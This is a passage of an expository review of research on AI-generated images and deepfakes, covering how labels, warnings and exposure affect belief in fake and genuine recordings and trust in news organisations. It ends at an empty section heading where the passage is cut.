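On average, participants said that every label had helped them at least somewhat to judge whether the content was true, even labels such as "AI-Generated" that describe only how it was made. Treating these labels as a sign that a post was misleading gave the right answer in this study, because the researchers had chosen only misleading images. It would give the wrong answer for an accurate report with an AI-generated illustration.

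These effects are far smaller than those of Clark and Lewandowsky's warnings. The prominence of the warning probably explains much of the difference, since some of Wittenberg and colleagues' participants said they hadn't noticed the banner at first, even with only one post to look at. Labels in a crowded feed may have even less effect. The experiments also took place when many Americans knew little about generative AI, and people may since have learned to pay more attention to such labels, or to ignore them.

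Labels seem to do even less to weaken an argument. Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan (2026), in *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, cite Gallegos and colleagues (2025), who found that AI-written political messages did not necessarily become less persuasive when readers correctly recognised them as such. This is less troubling than a fake confession that continues to influence people, because being synthetic undermines a confession but not an argument.

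### Effects on posts without labels

If a platform labels some fakes, viewers may assume that everything else is real. Researchers had already found that fact-check warnings on some false headlines made people slightly more willing to believe false headlines without a warning.

Pawelczyk and colleagues tested this idea with images in April 2025. They showed 877 German Instagram users 12 posts each, mostly about politics. Six contained real news photographs and six images that AI had generated or altered. One group saw no labels. For the other participants, three of the six AI images, chosen at random, had a label reading either "AI-generated" or "Misleading". Participants said whether the event in each image had taken place.

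The "AI-generated" label lowered belief in the labelled images by 0.27 standard deviations, and the "Misleading" label lowered it by 0.28. The text under "Misleading" also said that the post contained AI-generated media, so the experiment compared a process label with a combined process and harm label. The similar effects may not mean that the wording hardly matters, because the experiment didn't test a harm label alone.

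People who saw labels on some images were also more willing to believe the images without labels, by 0.057 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the direct effect. Part of this increase may be a benefit, because most of the unlabelled images were real. Belief in real photographs rose by 0.024 on a scale from 0 to 1, and belief in unlabelled AI images by 0.011. Only the increase for real photographs was statistically significant, but the experiment was too small to show that the two increases differed.

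Even if the smaller increase is real, labels would still reduce average belief in fakes unless they covered very few of them. In this experiment, a label lowered belief in an AI image by about 0.09 on the same scale. If belief in each unlabelled fake rose by 0.011, average belief in fakes would rise only if the platform labelled fewer than about one in nine. If it rose by 0.019, the average increase for all unlabelled images, the threshold would be about one in six. These thresholds assume that the increase stays the same however many labels people see, but it would probably shrink if labels were rare. The average also counts every fake equally, although one important unlabelled fake could do more harm than many labels on trivial ones prevent.

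Labels describe where an image came from, but people use them to judge whether a claim is true. *Unspectacular Feed* (LeeYouk and Karahalios, 2026) summarises an experiment by Höltervennhoff and colleagues in which labels reduced belief in false claims illustrated with AI-generated images, as intended. But participants also became more willing to believe false claims illustrated with human-made images, and more sceptical of true claims illustrated with labelled AI images.

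Most of the misleading posts that Chrysidis and colleagues collected from X used real recordings with false captions, so the increase in belief in false claims with human-made images could matter more in practice than any extra trust in unlabelled fakes. A platform that labelled synthetic images perfectly would still leave those posts unlabelled, and users who had come to rely on labels might find the posts more convincing.

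Platforms can also label genuine recordings by mistake. In their second experiment, Clark and Lewandowsky told some participants that the real film of Carter was a deepfake. Their average guilt rating was 1.29, compared with 2.18 among people who saw the film without a warning, so the false label removed a little over a third of the real film's effect. In the third experiment, a false label on the real recording of the influencer had no clear effect on whether people believed her confession or thought the recording was fake.

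Viewers may resist a label that calls a video fake when they can't find anything wrong with the video. In all three experiments, most of those who had read a specific warning and thought the deepfake was fake gave reasons based on the video itself, such as visual flaws. Only 20% to 43% mentioned the warning. If people mainly accept labels they can confirm by looking, labels will become less effective as the visible flaws disappear. The source of the label may matter too. Clark and Lewandowsky, whose warnings seemed to come from the social media platform, suggest testing whether people trust a fact-checker or the police more.

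False labels that people accept can have effects that last for days. Hameleers and Marquart (2023) showed people an accusation that an authentic video message was misinformation or disinformation. The accusation lowered the video's credibility, and the effect remained three days later among the 788 people who took part in the second wave. The accusation did not change what people thought about the policies discussed in the video.

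### How many fakes get a label

LeeYouk and Karahalios describe an audit in which Rijsbosch and colleagues uploaded AI-generated content to Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube. The files carried standard provenance signals, which are marks or records that identify a file as AI-made. The platforms labelled only 61% of these uploads and commonly removed the signals after upload. The researchers also found labels on 33% of deepfakes that experts had identified in areas of serious public risk.

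The 61% figure comes from a test that should have been easy, because the files contained the information that platforms needed. A forger can often remove this information by taking a screenshot. The 33% figure is closer to the situation that worries people, but it counts only deepfakes that experts could recognise. Platforms probably label a smaller share of those that experts miss.

These gaps limit what labels can achieve even when they work. In the American and German experiments, an "AI-Generated" label lowered belief by an estimated 0.14 to 0.27 standard deviations. If that effect holds and a third of deepfakes get a label, average belief across all deepfakes would fall by only 0.05 to 0.09 standard deviations. Viewers also can't conclude much from a missing label.

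Platforms rely partly on creators to declare their use of AI, but creators have reasons not to. LeeYouk and Karahalios cite 13 experiments by Schilke and Reimann in which people trusted someone less after that person disclosed using AI, whether or not disclosure was compulsory. LeeYouk and Karahalios also interviewed a creator who had used AI to extend magazine images to fit a layout and hadn't disclosed it. The creator saw this as a minor edit and feared that an AI label would make people assume the whole post was synthetic and scroll past.

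LeeYouk and Karahalios propose replacing the single label with a record of which parts of an image AI changed, how and why. In a test with 15 creators and 15 viewers, the viewers consulted these records, but approving of a disclosure did not consistently lead them to trust what the image showed. The test was too small to measure effects on belief. A forger would also have little reason to fill in the record honestly.

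### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act came into force in August 2024. Under Article 50, people and organisations that use AI to make a deepfake must disclose that the content is artificial. The Act also requires synthetic content to carry marks that software can detect. It exempts some standard edits from marking and adapts the disclosure rule for works that are evidently artistic, fictional or satirical. Pawelczyk and colleagues reported that these duties were scheduled to apply from August 2026, with fines of up to €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual revenue.

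In September 2025, China began requiring both visible labels and hidden ones in metadata on all AI-generated text, images, audio and video, with penalties for removing labels or for marking human-made content as AI-generated. California's AI Transparency Act, passed in September 2024, requires the AI providers it covers to embed hidden disclosures in generated images, video and audio, and to offer users a visible one. A 2023 US executive order promoted watermarking standards, but the Trump administration repealed it in 2025.

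The European disclosure rule calls for a process label, the kind that barely changed people's willingness to share in Wittenberg and colleagues' experiments. It also requires the person who makes a deepfake to disclose it, and someone forging a politician's confession is unlikely to comply. Machine-readable marks could help platforms catch such a forgery without the forger's cooperation, but only if the forger's tool adds them and the platform reads them instead of removing them.

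Clark and Lewandowsky conclude that governments and platforms should consider removing or prohibiting deepfakes as well as labelling them. Their results show that a deepfake can keep a substantial part of its effect despite a warning, at least in a fictional case and immediately after viewing. But removal, like labelling, depends on finding the fakes, and removing a genuine recording by mistake would do more damage than mislabelling it, because nobody could watch it and judge for themselves.

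## Whether people come to doubt genuine photographs and videos

A platform that wrongly labels a genuine recording as a deepfake gives its users a reason to doubt it, but people may also doubt unlabelled genuine recordings because they have seen synthetic media or heard a lot about them. Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow (2022), in *The Negative Consequences of Informing Voters about Deepfakes*, recount a case from Pennsylvania in which police accused a woman of making a deepfake of high-school cheerleaders vaping, to get them thrown off their squad. Forensic experts later found no evidence that anyone had manipulated the video. The arresting officer said he had relied on his "naked eye".

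To test whether exposure to synthetic media, or to talk about them, lowers people's belief in authentic recordings, researchers need to show the same genuine recordings to people with and without that exposure. They also need to include some fakes to tell whether people have become better judges or just more suspicious. In some experiments, researchers ask participants where a recording came from, and in others they ask whether the event took place. The answers can differ.

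### How many real images people reject

*Detecting Synthetic, Doubting Authentic* describes a preregistered experiment in which 1,800 people judged whether political images that had circulated on social media were authentic or AI-generated. Each person saw a random selection from a pool of forty images, balanced between authentic and AI-generated images and between pro-Democratic and pro-Republican ones. Participants called 58.83% of the images AI-generated, though the true share was 50%. They recognised 81.81% of the AI-generated images but mistook 35.86% of the authentic photographs for AI-generated ones.

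The researchers call this an AI attribution bias. The two accuracy rates imply a sensitivity (d′) of about 1.27 and a response criterion (c) of about −0.27, which indicates a clear bias towards answering "AI-generated".

But the lean is weaker evidence of distrust in real photographs than it seems. In the detection tests by Xue and colleagues, Sarfraz and colleagues, and Cooke and colleagues, people rejected between 35% and 37% of the real items. Sarfraz and colleagues describe a bias towards assuming that clips are synthetic, but the average rates in all three tests imply no lean towards "AI-generated", because participants caught only 39% to 62% of the fakes. The criterion c measures a viewer's threshold from the midpoint between the average real item and the average fake. When fakes are easier to spot, that midpoint moves further from the real items, so a viewer who is just as suspicious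 of real photographs as before gets a more negative c. The people judging political images may therefore have been no more suspicious than anyone else, and may just have seen more obvious fakes.

Participants still rejected more than a third of the real political photographs, which is a lot. They often misjudged authentic images that conflicted with their partisan views, as Barari and colleagues' participants did with real clips of Obama and Trump. It makes some sense to demand better evidence for a surprising claim, but recordings can correct people's mistaken views of a politician only if people sometimes accept unwelcome recordings.

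Participants who knew more about generative AI were mainly better at recognising synthetic images. Those who scored high on actively open-minded thinking, a willingness to consider evidence against one's own views, were better at recognising both synthetic and authentic images. If these correlations reflect causes, teaching people how generators work would do less to keep them from doubting real photographs than teaching them to consider evidence against their own views.

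The experiment had no group that had never encountered synthetic media, so it shows how much doubt there is but not whether synthetic media caused it. Some participants might have rejected the same photographs as "photoshopped" fifteen years ago.

### Seeing synthetic media

In *Seeing Is Not Believing*, Wolf, Samaradivakara and colleagues at the MIT Media Lab (2026) showed one group of participants AI-generated videos, clearly disclosed as such, and showed a control group videos made by people. Both groups then watched another set of videos, all made by people. Those who had started with AI videos reported more doubt about whether the later ones were authentic, less confidence in their judgments, and more of what the researchers call perceptual disruption. They also felt less socially connected.

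The researchers disclosed which videos were AI-generated, so this doubt did not come from discovering a deception. If the result holds up, users would become somewhat warier of real videos even on a platform that labelled every synthetic one.

The experiment had only 100 participants, which is a reason for caution. If the researchers divided them evenly, even an effect of more than half a standard deviation would have had only about an 80% chance of reaching statistical significance. Experiments this small tend to exaggerate the effects they find, because only large estimates reach significance. Participants also saw the real videos straight after the AI ones, so we don't know whether the doubt lasted for minutes or days.

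Participants may also have given the answers they thought the researchers wanted, which psychologists call a demand effect. Someone who has just watched a series of videos she was told were AI-generated, and is then asked how much she doubts the next ones, can easily guess the purpose of the study. Even if she answers sincerely, she may reasonably expect more AI videos from these researchers without becoming more doubtful of her own feed. Separating the effect of seeing AI videos from the effect of expecting them would require a third group that was only told that some participants were watching AI videos. The later videos also included no fakes, so nobody knows whether the doubtful group would have been better at spotting them.

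In a German experiment by Pawelczyk and colleagues, people who saw labels on some AI images became slightly more willing to believe real photographs without labels. The control group saw the same AI images unlabelled, so the experiment measured the effect of labelling synthetic images. Wolf and colleagues measured the effect of seeing synthetic videos instead of none, so both results could be right even though they seem to conflict. Synthetic media might make people doubt everything they see, and labels might then reduce that doubt a little by showing people what to doubt.

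*It Works When It Works*, a study of AI labels on political images, found that seeing labelled synthetic images had almost no overall effect on whether people thought a human had made later, unlabelled ones. The researchers attribute this to two effects that cancelled out: the missing label made the later images seem more authentic, while the earlier labels made people more sceptical in general. This explanation is less certain than the overall result, because separating the two effects usually requires assumptions that an experiment can't check. The later images were also synthetic, so the balance between the effects might differ for real photographs.

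In the same study, the effect of labels depended on which question researchers asked. Labels made people think humans had played less of a part in creating an image, whether or not AI had generated it, but had no effect on how truthful people thought the images were.

Doubt can also spread from an image to the message around it. *Detection and Spill-Over Effects of AI-Generated Images in Political Messages* reports two preregistered experiments in which a total of 890 German speakers saw posts by fictional charities and campaign groups. The posts contained real photographs, labelled AI images or unlabelled AI images. Among people far from the political centre, labels could lower the credibility of the message and its source. How strongly an image seemed to document an event made no difference to people's reactions. This counts slightly against Rini's theory that recordings matter because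 they serve as evidence, which implies that people should object most to synthetic images presented as proof. A study using organisations that people already knew and relied on for evidence would test the theory better.

### Hearing about deepfakes

Far more people have heard about political deepfakes than have knowingly watched one. In two preregistered online experiments with Americans in 2020, Ternovski and colleagues tested whether hearing about deepfakes is enough to create doubt.

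In the first experiment, 1,396 people watched an actor playing a fictional politician who promised to make doctors try essential oils on cancer patients before using conventional medicine. Half the participants saw the original film and half saw a deepfake version with a swapped face. Half of each group also saw a warning above the video that computer scientists were increasingly concerned about deepfakes, which could make people appear to say things they had never said. The warning did not identify this video as a deepfake. At the end, participants rated, from −3 to +3, how much they agreed that a computer had faked or manipulated the video.

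The warning raised this rating by 0.5 points for the deepfake and by 0.73 points for the real film. The difference between the two increases was not statistically significant, but a useful warning would have raised suspicion of the deepfake more. Participants could not tell the two versions apart with or without the warning.

The second experiment used genuine footage of Mitt Romney, a Republican, promising in a 2002 debate to "preserve and protect a woman's right to choose". The researchers chose it because few Republicans take that position and few voters know that Romney once did. They analysed the answers of 1,925 people who knew which party he belonged to. The warning raised the rating by 0.26 points, a smaller effect than in the first experiment but clearly distinguishable from zero.

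| | Disagreed that it was a deepfake | Neither | Agreed that it was a deepfake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deepfake of fictional politician, no warning | 43.7% | 32.1% | 24.2% |
| Deepfake of fictional politician, warning | 25.7% | 38.9% | 35.4% |
| Real video of Romney, no warning | 29.9% | 45.9% | 24.2% |
| Real video of Romney, warning | 24.8% | 40.6% | 34.6% |

A warning moved about one in ten people to call the video a deepfake, whether they watched an actual deepfake or real footage of Mitt Romney, a former presidential candidate. Even without a warning, nearly a quarter of those who watched the Romney video thought it was fake, and more were undecided than convinced it was real.

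The warning about deepfakes was true, but it also made people less likely to believe, correctly, that Romney had once supported women's access to abortion. When participants were asked whether he ever had, the share who answered "true" was 14.1 percentage points lower among those who had read the warning. When they instead had to name three facts about him in their own words, the warning reduced the share who described him as pro-choice by 3.1 points. The second effect is smaller partly because many people would not think to mention abortion at all.

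However, the placement of the warning probably explains part of the effect. People expect a warning to be there for a reason, so someone who sees one about deepfakes directly above a video may conclude that it refers to that video, even if it is worded generally. Ternovski and colleagues acknowledge that people usually learn about deepfakes from the news, often long before they see a particular clip, and that the effect might fade in between. They also point out that news coverage is often more alarming than their warning, and that people see it repeatedly.

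Clark and Lewandowsky's general warning did not make people more likely to think a filmed confession was a deepfake. But each group had fewer than 50 people, so the study could easily have missed an effect as large as the one in the Romney experiment.

In *Echoes of Doubt*, Tulin, Pantazi and colleagues (2025) avoided the placement problem by separating the warning from the items being judged. In November 2023 they showed some of their 897 Canadian participants a two-minute video about using ChatGPT and the image generator Midjourney to fabricate a news story that Vladimir Putin had been convicted of war crimes. Others saw a similar video about making art, in which the tools produced a poem and a picture of a car made of potatoes. A control group saw no video. Everyone then judged eight news items, each with a headline and an image, of which four were genuine and four were AI-generated and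 false. The researchers asked whether each event had ever occurred, so their results concern belief in events and not just in images.

The disinformation video raised the odds of participants calling an item false by 16%, or about four percentage points. The increase was about the same for genuine and false news, and participants became no better at telling them apart. Many wrote that the video had scared them and that they no longer knew "what to believe". The art video had a slightly smaller effect that was not statistically significant, but the difference between the two videos' effects was not significant either. The experiment therefore can't show whether people reacted to the talk of disinformation or just to seeing what the tools could do.

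Even the disinformation video's effect is less certain than implied by the paper's subtitle, which states that information about generative AI "Decreases Believability of News". The significant result comes from an analysis that counted each of more than 7,000 answers separately, although each participant gave eight. One person's answers tend to be similar, so this method can make chance differences look significant. When Tulin and colleagues instead calculated a response criterion for each person, it averaged −0.07 in the control group and −0.22 in the disinformation group, but the differences between groups were not statistically significant. A two-minute video probably does make people a little more suspicious, but this experiment alone doesn't establish that.

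Neither team found that a warning improved detection. A simple explanation is that telling people fakes exist gives them a reason to answer "fake" more often but no information about which items are fake. Lewis and colleagues drew a similar lesson from their Tom Cruise experiment, in which a warning didn't enable people to look more closely and find the flaws themselves. They concluded that warnings may have to rely on viewers' trust in whoever issues them, and that some viewers may dismiss a warning as politically motivated. Ternovski and colleagues limit their conclusion to alarmist messages and note that some kinds of training have improved detection somewhat.

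### Learning that one was fooled

People who discover that they have fallen for a deepfake have more reason for doubt than people who have only read a warning. *After Deception* (Weikmann, Greber and Nikolaou, 2025) studied this discovery in an experiment with 951 German participants. Each participant encountered either a deepfake or authentic material, as audio, ordinary video or 360-degree video. The researchers asked how credible participants found audio-visual media in general and how well they thought they could tell real media from fake. They then revealed whether the item was real and asked again.

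The credibility of media fell in all three formats among people who learned that the item was fake, but not among those who had encountered authentic material. Both groups answered the questions twice, so repetition alone can't explain the fall. However, only the deceived group had an obvious cue that the researchers expected a change.

People became less confident that they could tell real from fake even when the item was authentic. Being asked about deepfakes may be enough to make someone realise that they had accepted a recording without checking it and could have been wrong. Losing some confidence isn't necessarily bad, since the least accurate participants in Xue and colleagues' test had expected to do much better than they did.

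These participants learned the truth within minutes, from the researchers who had deceived them. In a feed, many people who believe a fake never see a correction, so they don't have this reason to doubt other recordings. The effect may be strongest for fakes that become famous after fact-checkers expose them. Fact-checking could therefore make people doubt genuine recordings, and studies of corrections would miss this if they only measured belief in the corrected item. The experiment didn't test whether the fall in credibility lasted.

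### How suspicious people watch

Suspicion may also affect what people notice. In *How do people watch AI-generated videos of physical scenes?*, Shi, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tracked the eyes of 40 people as they watched five-second clips. Half the clips were real and half came from Google's Veo 3.1, and none showed identifiable people. Participants first watched 20 clips normally and described each in a sentence. They then watched another 20 and said whether AI had made each one.

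When participants were looking for signs of AI, their eyes rested more briefly on each spot in the synthetic clips and jumped further between spots. In one clip, a burning stick pops a balloon. People who weren't checking for AI looked mostly at the balloon, while those who were spent more time on the apparatus nearby, where one rod had turned into two. The double rod is a good clue that the clip is synthetic, but someone studying it may miss the balloon popping. Shi and colleagues did not test whether people understood or remembered less of the clips they were checking.

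People looked at real and synthetic clips in almost the same way. Their gaze did vary with what they believed a clip to be, at least when it was synthetic. Participants looked at more spots in synthetic clips they judged real, perhaps because they kept searching for a flaw and didn't find one. They were right 66.4% of the time and called roughly a third of the real clips AI-generated, as people had in other tests.

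Shi and colleagues conclude that the mere possibility of AI changes how people watch videos. Their experiment supports a narrower claim, because participants were told to look for AI. For real clips, the only significant difference between the two tasks was that people's pupils were smaller when they checked for AI. The researchers interpret this as a sign of less mental effort, but everyone did the checking task second, so tiredness or boredom could also explain it.

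Comments on social media show that some people become suspicious of footage without an experimenter prompting them, but not how common this is. *Do deepfake videos undermine our epistemic trust?* (2023) analysed tweets that discussed deepfakes during the Russian invasion of Ukraine. In 85 of them, fear of deepfakes had undermined the writer's trust in footage from the war, in some cases to the point of trusting none of it. One user wrote of a video that "all possibilities need to be considered", while adding that it was not fake. Other users were more discriminating, pointing out signs that a video was not a deepfake (25 tweets) or that it was (11 tweets). Since the researchers only looked at tweets about deepfakes, they would have missed anyone who believed the footage without comment.

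Shen, Bhatta and colleagues (2025), in *User Negotiations of Authenticity, Ownership, and Governance on AI-Generated Video Platforms*, studied 254 comments on 41 videos on Sora, where AI generates all the videos. Some users said they had briefly forgotten this and taken a clip for real. Others had begun to doubt that the other commenters were human. One wrote, "I'm convinced all of these comments are bots", and another thought that half the profiles looked generated. Some of these remarks were jokes, and the study excluded very short comments and videos with fewer than ten comments. Still, such doubts could weaken shared reality, which depends on people knowing what others accept, because users who think the other commenters are machines can't learn that from them. None of the experiments measured this possibility.

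### When doubt is warranted

A policy of doubting some recordings will sometimes lead people to doubt genuine ones by mistake, but it may still be sensible if enough recordings are fake.

Suppose a viewer flags 60% of fake clips and 35% of real ones as AI-generated, which is close to the rates found in many tests. She watches 2,000 clips in each of two feeds, one where 5% of the clips are fake and one where half are.

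| | 5% of clips are fake | 50% of clips are fake |
|---|---|---|
| Fakes she flags | 60 | 600 |
| Fakes she doesn't flag | 40 | 400 |
| Real clips she flags | 665 | 350 |
| Real clips she doesn't flag | 1,235 | 650 |
| Chance that a flagged clip is fake | 8% | 63% |
| Chance that an unflagged clip is real | 97% | 62% |

She is equally good at telling real clips from fake ones in both feeds, and equally quick to flag a clip as fake. In the first feed, eleven of every twelve clips she flags are real. She judges about 65% of all clips correctly, but would have judged about 95% correctly if she had believed everything. In the second feed, most of the clips she flags are fake, and she judges 62.5% of all clips correctly, compared with 50% if she had believed everything.

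So in the first feed, she should almost never reject a clip on its looks alone, unless believing a fake would be much worse than doubting a real clip. Under the signal detection model, her threshold makes sense in that feed only if believing a fake is about 18 times as bad as doubting a real clip. That is hardly ever true of a video of a dog on a skateboard, but it may be true of one in which her bank's manager asks her to transfer her savings.

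In most laboratory tests, as in the second feed, about half the images are synthetic. Participants in a study about AI images also have good reason to expect many of them, and someone who expected 60% to be synthetic could reasonably call 59% AI-generated. In *Detecting Synthetic, Doubting Authentic*, participants' lean towards calling images AI-generated barely reduced their accuracy. They got about 73% of the images right, and under the same model, people with equal sensitivity and no lean would have got about 74%. A half-and-half test can therefore make reasonable caution look like a bias. It can also hide how many errors the same caution would cause in a feed with few fakes. If those participants applied the same threshold to a feed with 5% fakes, only about 11% of the images they flagged would be synthetic.

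They might not apply the same threshold, since Josephs and colleagues' participants became more willing to answer "real" when fakes were rarer. But without the feedback those participants received, people may judge how common fakes are from what they hear about them, which is why the warnings in Ternovski and colleagues' experiments matter. A warning can improve people's judgment if they underestimate how common fakes are, but worsen it if they already overestimate how common they are.

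The correct estimate also depends on what a person is watching, so the same person could be too trusting on one page and too suspicious on another. Kapwing classed 57% of the videos on TikTok's hashtag pages for children's content as AI slop, but under 2% of those on its fitness pages. If those were the true shares of fakes, a clip flagged by the viewer in the example would have about a 69% chance of being synthetic on the children's pages and about a 3% chance on the fitness pages.

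Unlike participants in most of these tests, she can also leave the question open until she finds out who filmed the clip and whether anyone else recorded the event. Tulin and colleagues note that scepticism that leads people to check may offset some of the harm of trusting less. Someone who flags a real video of a burning warehouse as fake may find the fire brigade's report a minute or two later and correct her mistake, or she may scroll on and never believe there was a fire. A test that offers only "real" and "fake" as answers would record the same error in both cases.

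## Effects on trust in news organisations and on news reading

*Deepfakes and Disinformation* (Vaccari and Chadwick, 2020) reports one of the first experiments on political deepfakes, which tested the idea that deepfakes may do more harm by leaving people unsure than by fooling them. The experiment used a video BuzzFeed published in April 2018, in which Barack Obama seems to insult Donald Trump with a swear word. Partway through, a split screen reveals that the comedian Jordan Peele is doing the voice.

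Researchers showed each person in a representative UK sample of 2,005 one of three versions of a synthetic video in which Barack Obama appears to call Donald Trump an insulting name. They then asked whether Obama had ever called Trump that name.

| Version | "Yes" | "Don't know" |
|---|---|---|
| 4-second clip of the insult | 14.9% | 35.1% |
| 26-second clip ending with the insult | 16.4% | 36.9% |
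| Full video, including the reveal | 16.9% | 27.5% |

The two cut versions deceived no more people than the full one, but seeing a cut version raised the share of people who were unsure by 8.5 percentage points. Vaccari and Chadwick then tested whether this uncertainty lowered trust in news on social media. People who were unsure trusted it less, by 0.175 points on a four-point scale, after adjusting for how much they had trusted it before the video. Multiplying the two figures gives the effect on trust that passes through uncertainty, a fall of 0.015 points.

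That effect is tiny, and only its first step rests on random assignment, because the researchers could assign people to a video but not to a state of uncertainty. A cautious person might hesitate both to say what Obama had ever called anyone in private and to trust the news, without one causing the other. Overall, people who saw the cut versions trusted news on social media about as much as people who saw the full one. Every group also saw a deepfake, so the clips may not have lowered trust. The full video, which ends with a warning about deepfakes, may instead have raised it through its explanation.

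Even a solid result would have concerned only news on social media, and people can lose trust in their feeds without losing trust in a newspaper. Someone who sees a video of a collapsing bridge and can't tell whether it is real may decide that journalists can't tell either, and trust the pictures in her newspaper less. Or she may turn to the newspaper because she expects its reporters to have checked with the highways department. She could also do both, trusting the newspaper a little less but relying on it more because her other sources have got worse faster.

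### More false headlines

People who see more fake news tend to trust the mainstream media less. *Misinformation in action*, which combined repeated surveys with records of people's online activity, found this link among supporters of both American parties. But people who already distrust the mainstream media may seek out alternatives, including fake ones, so the link doesn't show that fake news caused the distrust. Among moderates and conservatives, exposure to fake news also predicted more confidence in political institutions, so it wasn't linked to a general loss of trust.

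*Exposure to Higher Rates of False News Erodes Media Trust* (Altay, Lyons and Modirrousta-Galian, 2023) reports two online experiments in which 2,735 Americans each rated the accuracy of about 18 headlines. The researchers randomly varied the share of false headlines from 17% to 83%. Seeing a higher share of false headlines lowered participants' reported trust in the news. It didn't change how well they told true headlines from false ones, but it made them overestimate that ability more.

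The researchers changed one of their main conclusions between the 2023 preprint and the 2024 journal article. In the preprint, whose title ended with "Fuels Skepticism in News Judgment", they reported that a higher share of false headlines also made people more sceptical, so they more often rated true news as false. In the journal article, whose title ends with "Fuels Overconfidence", they found that the share of false headlines had no effect on how accurate people thought the headlines were, according to the abstract reprinted on the blog Ethical Psychology (2025). The number of participants is the same, so the change presumably came from a new analysis rather than new data.

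The published version is safer to rely on than the preprint. If the preprint was right, a flood of falsehoods makes people reject true reports, but if the published version is right, people say they trust the news less and still judge each report much as they would have anyway. In that case, a fall in trust on a questionnaire may be weak evidence of what people believe.

The experiment used text headlines, so applying its result to synthetic video is an inference. Video could have a larger effect, because it is disturbing to learn that you can't trust your own eyes. It could also have a smaller one, because people may blame AI or the platform for a fake clip, whereas a false headline looks like the work of a news organisation. The experiment also used far higher shares of false news than people normally see. Thorson (2024), in *How News Coverage of Misinformation Shapes Perceptions and Trust*,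 cites an estimate that fake news made up 0.15% of Americans' daily media exposure.

### News about misinformation

Thorson found that trust in newspapers can rise when people think about misinformation. In her first experiment, Americans who read headlines about misinformation, such as one about Google's plan to combat fake news, trusted the media about 0.1 points more on a four-point scale than those who read headlines about elections or no headlines.

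Her second experiment used a nationally representative sample of 2,118 people and a much milder intervention. She asked some participants how closely they were following recent news stories about political misinformation before she asked them about trust. She asked the others about those stories last. This reminder of the problem lowered trust in news on social media and raised trust in print news. It also reduced people's average estimate of how much print news is misinformation, from 30.3% to 27.6%.

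Thorson argues that talk of misinformation reminds people what journalists are for. In a small follow-up with 240 people, 58% of those who had read headlines about misinformation mentioned professional standards, such as checking sources, when asked what makes a news source trustworthy, compared with 45% of those who had read election headlines. News coverage encourages people to contrast journalism with social media, because the articles Thorson analysed mostly blamed social media for misinformation.

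An experiment with a German newspaper mentioned deepfakes specifically and made participants feel that they had been fooled themselves. None of the experiments above did either.

### A quiz for newspaper readers

For *GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption* (2025), Campante, Durante and colleagues worked with the *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, a respected German national newspaper where one of the four researchers works. In February and March 2025, the newspaper invited subscribers by email, and a small share of website visitors through a pop-up, to take a short quiz. Half of the 17,199 participants saw three pairs of pictures, each with one real photograph and one AI-generated image, and had to say which was which. The control group saw only real photographs and had to name the countries where they were taken.

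People got 28% of the answers right on the AI quiz, barely more than the 25% expected from guessing among four options. The control group got 88% right.

Taking the AI quiz raised concern about misinformation by 0.3 and lowered trust in news by 0.1 standard deviations. Yet people who took it made 2.5% more visits to the newspaper's site over the following days. After five months, subscriber retention was 1.1% higher than in the control group, and about a third fewer people had cancelled.

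Campante and colleagues (2026) presented fuller results under the same title, which show how large these effects were. The 0.1 is for an index of trust in six outlets and platforms. Trust in the *Süddeutsche Zeitung* fell by 0.019 on a scale from 0 to 3, equivalent to about one reader in fifty moving down one step. Among the roughly 6,000 people whose browsing the researchers could follow, the increase in visits was about one page visit for every three readers over three days. After five months, about 4% of the control group had cancelled, compared with about 3% of those who took the AI quiz. That is fewer than 40 cancellations avoided among some 3,000 people, and the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from a quarter of that to nearly twice as large.

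The extra reading did not last long. When the researchers looked at days 6 to 10 separately, the increase was smaller and no longer statistically significant, and it kept shrinking after that. The publishers' trade body Digital Content Next reported that the increase continued for more than two weeks (Price, 2025, *AI increases misinformation–and the value of trusted news*), but that is true only if the average includes the strong first days.

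The effect on subscriptions grew from month to month while the effect on reading faded, which is a little odd. People may think about cancelling only when a payment is due, and remember the quiz then. Or the five-month figure may be partly luck. The researchers registered subscriptions as a main outcome before the experiment began (Campante, 2025, *AI Misinformation and Trust in News*), so they did not pick it after seeing the data, but they did not specify a month.

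The AI and geography quizzes also differed in difficulty, and any quiz that makes people feel ignorant might lead them to read a newspaper. Campante and colleagues checked this within the control group and found that people who found the geography questions hard behaved no differently from the rest. This is somewhat reassuring, though people who struggle with an easy quiz may be unusual in other ways. The researchers also ruled out the possibility that the AI quiz had simply made people want to read about AI.

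### Why people might read more of what they trust less

Campante and colleagues explain the result with a model in which readers want accurate information. Every outlet's reports contain some error, and readers want less news from outlets whose reports contain more. Generative AI adds error to all sources, but a careful outlet can keep some of it out. Trust in that outlet still falls because its reports become less reliable. If it keeps out enough of the added error, though, its advantage over other sources grows, and so does demand for its news.

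Suppose 2% of a newspaper's reports are wrong, compared with 10% of the posts in a feed, so the feed is five times as likely to mislead. AI then raises the feed's error rate by ten points, to 20%. If the newspaper keeps out 90% of these new errors, its rate rises only to 3%, and the feed is almost seven times as likely to mislead. If it keeps out only 50%, its rate rises to 7%, and the feed is less than three times as likely to mislead. With these numbers, the newspaper's advantage over the feed grows only if it stops more than 80% of the new errors. An outlet that mistakenly published synthetic pictures every week would lose readers' trust with no offsetting benefit.

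The extra visits fit the model only loosely. They came from people who already read the newspaper often, while light readers, who had more room to increase their reading, showed no change. The quiz also had no overall effect on how much people said they would pay for a subscription. Price reports a 3.5% rise in willingness to pay among readers who struggled most with the quiz, but struggling was not randomly assigned.

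Readers of the *Süddeutsche Zeitung* are also an unusual group. Of those who took the quiz, 94% were subscribers, and about half were 60 or older. In the control group, trust in the newspaper averaged 2.91 out of 3, compared with 0.82 for the tabloid *Bild* and 0.25 for X. The model gives no reason to expect the same result for a reader who trusts no outlet much more than any other, because no outlet would have gained an advantage with her. The same quiz might lower her trust and lead her to read less news of every kind.

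The readers' high trust may also help explain why this experiment's results differ from Thorson's, since trust at 2.91 out of 3 can hardly rise. That can't be the whole explanation, because trust in *Bild* fell too. A more likely reason is that Thorson's participants read about a problem on social media, whereas the German readers found that they couldn't recognise a real photograph, and newspapers print photographs too.

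The effects on attitudes may be short-lived. In February 2026 the researchers surveyed a different, smaller sample and found no effect of the quiz on concern about misinformation or on trust in any outlet. Trust in the *Süddeutsche Zeitung* averaged 2.997 out of 3 in that survey, so it had almost no room to rise, but concern about misinformation and trust in other outlets had plenty of room to change.

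### When readers suspect the newspaper's own picture

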